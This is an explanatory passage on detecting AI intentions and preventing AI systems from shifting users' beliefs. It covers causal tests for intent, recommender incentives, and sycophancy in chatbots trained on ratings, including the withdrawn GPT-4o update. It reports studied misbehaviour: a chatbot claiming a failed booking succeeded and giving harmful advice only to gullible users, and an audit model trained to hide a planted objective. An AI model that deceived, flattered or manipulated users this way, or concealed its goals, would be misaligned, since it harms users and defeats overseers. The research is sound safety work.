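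Ward and colleagues therefore let the investigator supply several outcomes together, as long as each one is needed to change the decision. If the investigator supplies any two benefits, keeping the money is worth 8 and Alice stops donating. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Her donation also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but this is a side effect because supplying it is never needed to make her stop.

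A similar refinement is needed when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines anyway. The spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. So the investigator also has to specify the combinations of chance events (the "settings") in which to supply the outcome, and include no more of them than necessary.

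### Causal influence models

Ward and colleagues make this precise with a structural causal influence model, a diagram with equations attached. It contains the agent's decision, a utility (a number for how well things go for the agent), and chance variables for everything else that matters. An arrow shows that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Every variable except the decision has an equation that determines it from chance and the variables that point to it. The agent's policy serves as the decision's equation.

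Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\big]$$

The left side is the agent's average utility under its own policy π. The right side is its average utility under the alternative policy if the variables Y, in the settings W, took the values that π would have given them. When the condition holds and nothing in Y or W is unnecessary, the agent intended those outcomes in those settings.

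The diagram alone can rule out an intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to the outcome and from there to its utility. In Bob's case, an arrow runs from the fire to the car, but none runs from the car to his utility. If he bore Alice a grudge, the diagram would need that arrow, and he might then intend to destroy the car. Whether an agent with such a chain has the intention also depends on the equations and probabilities.

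Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, had already found the same graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, choosing its influence on one variable separately from all its other effects would change its utility. An incentive is therefore a property of the situation, whereas an intention depends on the policy the agent actually follows.

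Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer raises the reward. This works only if the model predicts clicks from the preferences the user had before earlier posts influenced them. The graphical method cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and it depends on the arrows in the graph being correct.

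### A recommender with two winning policies

Ward and colleagues analyze a small recommender example adapted from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a simulation study by Evans and Kasirzadeh. A user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the system has access to this preference. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that matches their taste or is addictive, and the system receives a reward of 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't.

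A helpful policy, which always matches the user's taste, earns a reward of 1. An addictive policy, which always shows addictive content regardless of taste, also earns 1, so the reward doesn't favor either policy. If the user is immune to addictive content and watches only what matches their taste, the helpful policy still earns 1, but the addictive policy earns 0.

A system that follows the addictive policy intends the user to watch, because if the user were going to watch anyway, any other policy would do just as well. Whether the system also intends to make the user crave the content is less obvious. Ward and colleagues' model has no variable for craving, so the last two rows of the table use an extension that is not in their paper. In this extension, only addictive content normally creates a craving, but the investigator can also create one by other means. The last column shows a simple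 alternative policy for comparison.

| Situation | Helpful | Addictive | Always comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| User immune to addictive content | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| User will watch anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User will have the craving anyway, and it makes them watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User will have the craving anyway, but it doesn't affect watching | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the craving makes people watch, supplying it raises the always-comedy policy's reward from 0.5 to 1, the same as the addictive policy's. The system therefore intends the craving, but only in users who prefer drama, since comedy fans would have watched the comedies without it. If cliffhangers instead hold people's attention directly, and the craving comes later without affecting the viewing that earns reward, then supplying the craving leaves the always-comedy policy at 0.5, and the craving is a side effect.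 The system shows the same videos and users end up with the same craving in both cases, which differ only in what causes people to watch.

The result also depends on which alternative policy the investigator compares with the addictive one. If the alternative is the helpful policy, which already earns 1, the investigator need not supply anything to make it just as good. The system then intends nothing under the formal condition, not even that people watch.

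The tie breaks if the system misjudges the user's taste 20 per cent of the time. The helpful policy then earns 0.8, while the addictive one still earns 1. If craving makes people watch, the helpful policy would also earn 1 once craving was added. A system that follows the addictive policy therefore intends the craving, specifically in the users whose taste it has misjudged. The mistakes also create an instrumental control incentive, because they leave the addictive policy, which depends on craving, as the only optimal one. Without mistakes, the helpful policy is also optimal and gains nothing from craving, so the incentive does not hold for every optimal policy.

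### Choosing the alternative

Ward and colleagues took the idea of a set of alternatives from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). One example in that paper shows how the choice of alternatives can reveal a motive. A man can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If doing nothing is the only alternative considered, he intends only to save George. If the alternatives include saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes, because he would rather save two people if the shoes were safe.

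This is a reason for an audit to include what an honest system would have done among the alternatives it compares. The pump assistant's recommendation of Arden may look like an attempt to help the buyer if the only alternative is silence, but comparing it with an even-handed summary of both suppliers may show that it depends on the sale. The auditor should choose the alternatives before seeing the results, because someone who chooses them afterward could pick ones that support either verdict.

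Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition identifies the intended outcome differently. It starts with the variables the agent intends to affect, then requires the intended outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible. This gives a sensible verdict on a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Ward and colleagues reach the same verdict without requiring the intended outcome to be the best one, because even if the patient were certain to die without surgery, withholding it would be worse than giving the patient a chance.

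The best-outcome requirement causes problems when the best outcome depends on luck. Suppose the recommender earns most when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make this happen. Ward and colleagues point out that, under the older definition, the system intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep but not the viewing that its own choices produce. Under their definition, an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can affect, so the system intends the viewing its choices produce and not the viewing during sleep. Ashton also thinks that requiring the best outcome is too strict, since a merely good outcome may be reason enough to act.

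### The test as a procedure

An investigator usually doesn't know a system's utility or beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore also define a behavioural version of intention, based on Kenton and colleagues' adaptation criterion. The investigator holds fixed the outcome that the system is suspected of intending and checks whether the system changes its policy, a step that maximum entropy goal-directedness leaves out.

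Put into practice, the test might go as follows:

1. Name the suspected outcome and draw the chain of causes that could make it useful to the system.
2. Record how often the system shows the suspicious behaviour in ordinary cases.
3. Supply the outcome by some other means, change as little else as possible, and make sure the system can tell.
4. In separate cases, supply a different outcome of the same sort, as a control.
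5. See whether the behaviour becomes rarer when the suspected outcome is in place, and whether it does so in the control cases too.

Suppose the pump assistant often mentions an old Bexley recall, and the auditor suspects that it wants buyers to distrust Bexley. In the test cases, the buyers say at the start that they already distrust the company. If the assistant now leaves out the recall, it was probably mentioning the recall to create distrust. If it mentions the recall just as often, the distrust is more likely a side effect of a habit of listing recalls.

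The control matters most when the auditor tests whether the assistant's goal is the sale itself. An assistant with that goal may stop arguing for Arden once a buyer has signed with Arden, but an honest assistant would stop too, since the buyer no longer has a choice to make. So the auditor also tests the assistant with buyers who have signed with Bexley. An honest assistant should stop there as well, while one that wants Arden to get the sale has a reason to continue, perhaps by asking about the cancellation terms.

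### Results from games and language models

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random reachable places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though the coin was the only source of reward. Ward and colleagues conclude that such an agent did not intend to get the coin. They add that they could not check every combination of outcomes, so the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

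In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the first figure could have suggested that the agent had some interest in coins.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins wherever they were. By Ward and colleagues' test, an agent like this does intend to get the coin, because it changes course when the coin moves. Moving the coin is only a rough way of giving it to the agent, though, since the agent still has to go and touch it.

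In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing. Either it had come to pursue the instrumental goal of collecting keys for its own sake, or it had a habit that looked the same.

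Ward and colleagues looked for intent in a language model, GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin if he was not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

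In another exchange, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user's question already mentioned a banana but kept hinting when the question mentioned an apple, so it was trying to elicit "banana" specifically and not just the name of any fruit. In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and, once the user had said it, towards "banana", as one would expect if "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

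These are single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues present them as demonstrations. They counted any difference in meaning as a change of policy, but a model's answers can vary between runs and with small changes of wording. The banana goal was also stated in the prompt, so GPT-4 may have just been following instructions. To test for a hidden goal, an auditor would want many paired conversations, scored by someone who doesn't know which ones contain the intervention.

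### When the test misleads

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intention and intention proper coincide if the system chooses a best policy after every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems may violate either assumption. For example, once the user is certain to watch, all the recommender's policies earn 1, so it could keep showing addictive content even though this gains it nothing. The investigator would then miss the intention. One remedy is to penalise the suspicious behaviour slightly, so that the system has a reason to stop when the behaviour no longer achieves anything.

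A system may also fail to adapt because it acts badly on what it knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a language model moving around a grid world where the best moves were known, while researchers estimated its beliefs from its internal activations. The model could make a poor move even when it had the information it needed. Persistent behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an effect was unintended.

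An auditor can also wrongly infer intent, because a system may change its behaviour under an intervention for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If the pump assistant had learned to stop comparing suppliers whenever it saw the word "signed", it would pass the behavioural test for intending a sale. To check for this, the auditor can vary the wording or put the news in an order database instead of the buyer's message. The more consistently the assistant stops comparing suppliers across these versions, the less likely it is to be reacting to one word.

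Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to enough tasks for their result to apply approximately. They rely partly on Richens and Everitt (2024), who prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. But *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. So a chatbot could give excellent single answers without having any model of how they later change its user. The evidence for a causal model is stronger when a system succeeds at long tasks under changing conditions.

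Even if a system has a causal model, that model may differ from the investigator's. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

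Something similar may explain their most awkward result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives and stopped because he already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful once the user mentioned C-4 explicitly. In that case, it may have intended the user to learn how to make C-4, but the change in its behaviour is not good evidence of that intention. Under either explanation, the added sentence affected GPT-4 by naming the explosive, not only by saying that the user already knew how to make it.

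Asking a system what it believes may not settle such questions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a check on stated beliefs. Suppose the pump assistant gives many pumps the same 50 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but the ones it recommends last ten years more often than the others. Its choices must then draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out, so, at least if it is close to rational, those probabilities are not the beliefs behind its choices. A system that only produces text is harder to check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that such a model's statements are also its only actions. If two statements conflict, it is unclear which one reflects what the model believes. Tests in which the system places orders or moves money are more likely to reveal a contradiction.

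The choice of variables can also change which effects count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death. An auditor who treats "the buyer distrusts Bexley" and "the buyer rejects Bexley" as one variable could similarly fail to distinguish a means from an end.

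Finally, the intervention may reveal the test. If a buyer announces for no reason that he has already signed with Arden and then asks for a comparison, a capable model may identify the conversation as a test. If the model behaves well for that reason, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the supplied outcome made it stop. The control cases help if they are equally odd, because a model that is only responding to signs of a test should change its behaviour in those too. An auditor can do better still by using real conversations in which the outcome was already in place for ordinary reasons, such as those with buyers who had signed before they asked. These are harder to compare, since buyers who have signed may differ in other ways, but they contain no staged details for the model to detect.

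## Checking whether training rewards influence over people

Tests for goals and intentions need a working system to experiment on. A designer can start earlier, by asking whether the planned training would reward a system for changing people. Four questions help to find such an instrumental control incentive:

1. What does the reward measure?
2. Does it depend on what people later believe, want or do?
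3. Over what period does training add it up?
4. Can the system affect those beliefs, wants or actions within that period?

The answers for four possible rewards for the pump assistant might look like this:

| Reward | Depends on people's later states? | Period | Can the assistant affect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures it quotes match the makers' data sheets | No | One answer | Irrelevant |
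| A hired engineer rates the answer | Yes, the engineer's | One answer | Yes |
| The buyer clicks thumbs-up | Yes, the buyer's | One answer | Yes |
| The buyer places orders | Yes, the buyer's | A year | Yes, over many conversations |

With the data-sheet reward, the assistant gains nothing by influencing anyone. It might gain something with the other three rewards, but whether it learns to influence people also depends on how the designer trains it.

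### Changing the users instead of predicting them

A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away readers whose tastes it can't guess. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call any change that a system causes in its own input data auto-induced distributional shift. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

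Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. A learning algorithm reveals the incentive if a system trained with it would, given enough capacity and practice, pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. The system pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. An incentive can be present for a long time without any effect if the algorithm never connects the system's actions with their delayed results. They call such an incentive "hidden", meaning hidden from the learner.

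They built two unit tests, which are small tasks that each check for one fault. In both, a learner can improve its score in the intended way or by shifting its own data, and it fails if it shifts the data.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If its guesses didn't affect the numbers, the best guess would be zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Guessing just above 0.5 raises the average squared error on the first number from 1 to just over 1.25, but it lowers the total error if the second number normally varies enough.

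In the game test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that counts only the current round should always defect, which passes the test. An agent that cooperates gives up points now for easier conditions later, much as a recommender might give up a few clicks today to make a reader more predictable next month.

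Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes a model by running many copies at once and regularly replacing the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, and more frequent replacement made them fail more. The reward was unchanged, and each copy still learned only from the current round. But copies that happened to cooperate improved their own next round, so they tended to be ahead when the copies were compared, and were therefore more likely to be duplicated.

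Even without a population, Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of rounds in three out of five runs when set to ignore the future. An agent that mostly repeats its last move cooperates mainly after it has just cooperated, when rewards are high, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. Designers commonly use short-sighted rewards to keep a system from influencing its users for later gain, but this result shows that they can't rely on that setting alone.

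Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that influences one set of users has moved on before it can benefit. This brought behaviour in the unit tests close to normal, although with ten learners and a replacement after every step the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate; below that level, population-based training produced less change than ordinary training. Testing a weak prototype could therefore falsely reassure a designer.

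### Forecasting the change before release

The unit tests show whether an algorithm is prone to exploit its users, but not how far a particular product would change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to forecast this:

1. Collect records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
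2. Train a model that estimates each person's current preferences from their history, and check it by predicting their next choice. This step requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
3. Let the model stand in for the users while the new recommender makes its suggestions, and follow how the estimated preferences move.
4. Compare the movement with a set of "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designer has some reason to trust.

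Carroll and colleagues used two safe shifts. One is no change from the person's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural, is the drift that would occur if a recommender picked items at random.

They tested the method on artificial users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. These users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by shifting them toward those preferences. The table shows scores for four recommenders, based on how well the items users chose matched three sets of preferences. "Penalised" recommenders were also rewarded for the scores in the last two columns.

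| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Of the four recommenders, the unpenalised long-term one scored best on the usual measure, engagement at the time, but its recommendations had no value by the standards its users started with. Adding the penalty reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent and greatly improved its other two scores.

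These figures come from the simulated users' true preferences, but a real designer would have only the learned model's estimates. The penalised long-term recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one on those estimates, but they made the unpenalised one look better than it was. One unpenalised recommender, trained entirely against the learned model, had an estimated total of 7.17 and a true total of 3.36. The estimates are therefore better for ranking recommenders than for deciding that one of them is harmless. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that real people's preferences change for more complicated reasons than those of their simulated users.

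### Who decides which changes are safe

Both of their baselines are open to objection. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline would penalise a recommender for introducing someone to jazz. The natural baseline allows for change, and Carroll and colleagues mean it to approximate how a person would develop with access to everything and enough time to take it in. But it relies on random picks from a catalogue, so it depends on what whoever fills the catalogue chooses to include. If nine in ten available political videos favour one side, the baseline will be skewed towards that side.

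A penalty on every departure from the baseline might prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, which Krueger and colleagues want to avoid. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. This matters less if the baseline is used to flag systems for closer inspection than if it becomes the training objective, where it would shape what millions of people come to like. A company that earns money from engagement also has an incentive to choose a lenient baseline. It would be more credible if it fixed the baseline before seeing the forecast, published it, and reported results for several alternatives, including one chosen by users.

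### Language models trained on users' ratings

Recommenders choose from existing items, whereas a chatbot can write whatever earns a good rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with prior safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

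Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot's tool failed when it tried to book a ticket. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the user should go to New York in that weather. In other settings, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice, and to agree with extreme political views.

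At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. This was unrealistic for conversations resembling therapy, so Williams and colleagues split the users in that setting into a gullible group, who rewarded encouragement of their worst impulses, and an independent group, who didn't. The chatbot learned to tell the groups apart by users' background details. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, it gave those users harmful advice and behaved properly with everyone else.

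This hardly changes an average score. If 2 per cent of users are gullible and a chatbot mistreats all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 20 bad ones, and the score for the whole sample will fall by at most 2 per cent. A general benchmark may produce no bad conversations, because its questions give no hint that the user is gullible. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with 2 per cent gullible users, and it scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The difference in its behaviour became obvious when they gave it two nearly identical messages from users with different personalities. An auditor can test the pump assistant in the same way, by sending a request as an experienced engineer and then sending it again as a nervous new buyer.

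The attempts at prevention partly backfired. Adding ordinary safety training, up to 75 per cent of the data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to improve the chatbot's behaviour. Using a separate model to filter out harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter missed. When the researchers let the chatbot reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good.

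Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they admit that some of the simulated ratings are unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. They expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

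A few months later, a deployed product showed a milder version of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

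The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum thread, quotes the company as saying that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. By the four questions, the new signal should have raised concern before training began, because it covered a short period and depended on users' feelings, which the model could affect with every sentence.

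The review before release didn't stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were good. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over concerns about behaviour, even when the other results are good.

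The case supports Williams and colleagues' warning about user ratings, but it doesn't isolate the ratings' effect. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company didn't report retraining the model without the ratings. The case also doesn't show that the model targeted particular users. Its sycophancy was broad enough for OpenAI to recognise in a weekend, whereas a model that misled only one user in fifty could have stayed in use much longer.

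### Measuring whether the reward favours agreement

OpenAI discovered the problem after release, but a developer can look for the same tendency in the reward itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual way of training on human preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, without letting it stray too far from where it began. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

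$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the chatbot before this training, r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot initially agrees 20 per cent of the time. If agreeing earns 1 and correcting the user earns 0, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 per cent. If correcting earns the extra point instead, agreement falls to 8 per cent at β = 1. A chatbot that never agreed in the first place would not start to, because the formula only multiplies what is already there.

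The check is therefore to collect answers to the same prompt that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, then compare their average rewards. Shapira and colleagues did this for questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, with 64 answers of each kind per question. Publicly available reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The difference in average reward predicted how the chosen answers changed as the number of candidates grew, with sycophancy becoming more frequent on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less frequent on the others.

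An average can still mislead when training optimises strongly for reward, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would return agreement to 20 per cent. They haven't tested the penalty in a full training run, and it depends on software that can reliably recognise agreement, including agreement expressed through selective framing.

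Human preference data give mixed support to the idea that chatbots flatter because people reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three large collections of human choices. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was 1.5 points. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and many of the cases behind the positive margins were ones where the user was right.

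The results vary widely by rater. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly disfavoured it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' result, since a reward that favours correction on most questions can still increase agreement on the remaining third. The designer needs the breakdown by type of claim because the overall average can hide a problem here too.

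A developer can also replace human raters with a language model that marks answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make such a judge favour agreement. A small model trained on criteria that emphasised these values scored 2.95 points higher on inappropriate agreement than one trained on criteria that played them down. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The study shows that well-meant wording can reward sycophancy. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it tested only one model and deliberately selected values likely to have this effect.

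### Removing the reward for influence

Shapira and colleagues' penalty requires someone to specify the unwanted behaviour. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that requirement by removing the reward for any influence that runs through a chosen part of the world. They call that part "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify the correct ones.

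In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. A designer could penalise pushing, but would first have to anticipate that the agent might do it.

A path-specific objective instead calculates the reward for each action as if the action had not affected the person's position. Let Z stand for the delicate part, here the person's position. Ordinary training chooses an action a to maximise U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the value of Z after that action. The new objective is U(a, Z_ā), where ā is a default action, such as leaving the person alone. Even if the agent pushes the person off the path, the calculation treats the person as still on it, so the short way earns no reward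 and the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way, because it still responds to changes in the person's position that it had no reason to cause.

To use this for a recommender, the designer has to estimate how users' preferences would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted recommender, assuming some ordinary rate of drift, or freezing preferences at their current values. Everitt and colleagues' suggested remedy of rewarding clicks predicted from users' earlier preferences is an example of freezing. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Each slowed the change in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Context swapping looked better at first, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate and so increased the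 drift.

The method has two practical difficulties. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish what the delicate part would have done by default, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The designer also has to separate the delicate part from everything the system is supposed to affect. This is manageable for a news feed, but a chatbot is useful mostly because it changes what people believe. If training didn't reward the pump assistant for any change in a buyer's opinions, it would have no incentive to mention that a pump leaks.

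### Influence without an incentive

A system can still influence people after the incentive to do so is removed. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing each reader the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Something stable can still be easy to change deliberately, like a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suspect that political beliefs are fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides, but they know of no way to prove stability for a given system.

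Some of a chatbot's deference also exists before anyone rewards it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have learned only to continue text, to released chatbots. When a multiple-choice question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards that answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a source with a poor record. But when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often than its base did. Inspecting the reward could help explain why the trained versions back down more often.

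A business can also make a chatbot more compliant after training. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, as a product with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average, although the models and their rewards had not changed.

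## An audit of a model with a planted objective

A developer can examine the rewards to see what a model might have learned, but finding out what it did learn requires investigating the model itself, which researchers call an alignment audit. It is hard to tell whether the auditors did a good job. If they report no hidden goal in a commercial model, they may have missed one, and any goal they do report can't be checked against a known answer.

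Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a way round this problem. One team at the company trained a model to pursue an objective the team had chosen and not reveal it. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to find it, and the first team graded their answers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* that the project took several months because the researchers had to invent techniques for building a model whose hidden objective they could verify.

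### Training the model

The objective concerned the reward models that score a chatbot's answers in training. They make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about the mistakes could exploit them. The researchers wanted a chatbot that would do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew the scores were wrong. They call this reward-model sycophancy. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and trained it to do three things:

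1. **Know the errors.** The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make. In one, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. In another, they prefer Python code that names variables in a style most Python programmers avoid. The researchers generated a large number of documents about these errors, written like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and trained the model on them. This alone didn't make the model exploit the errors.
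2. **Exploit most of them.** The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, using sample answers to imitate and reinforcement learning. They held out the other five.
3. **Never admit it.** Without further training, the model readily said that it wanted a high score. So, alongside the training on the 47 errors, the researchers taught it not to reveal its reasons. Part of this was teaching it that reward models punish such admissions, which gives a model that wants a high score a reason to keep quiet.

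### One objective or 47 habits

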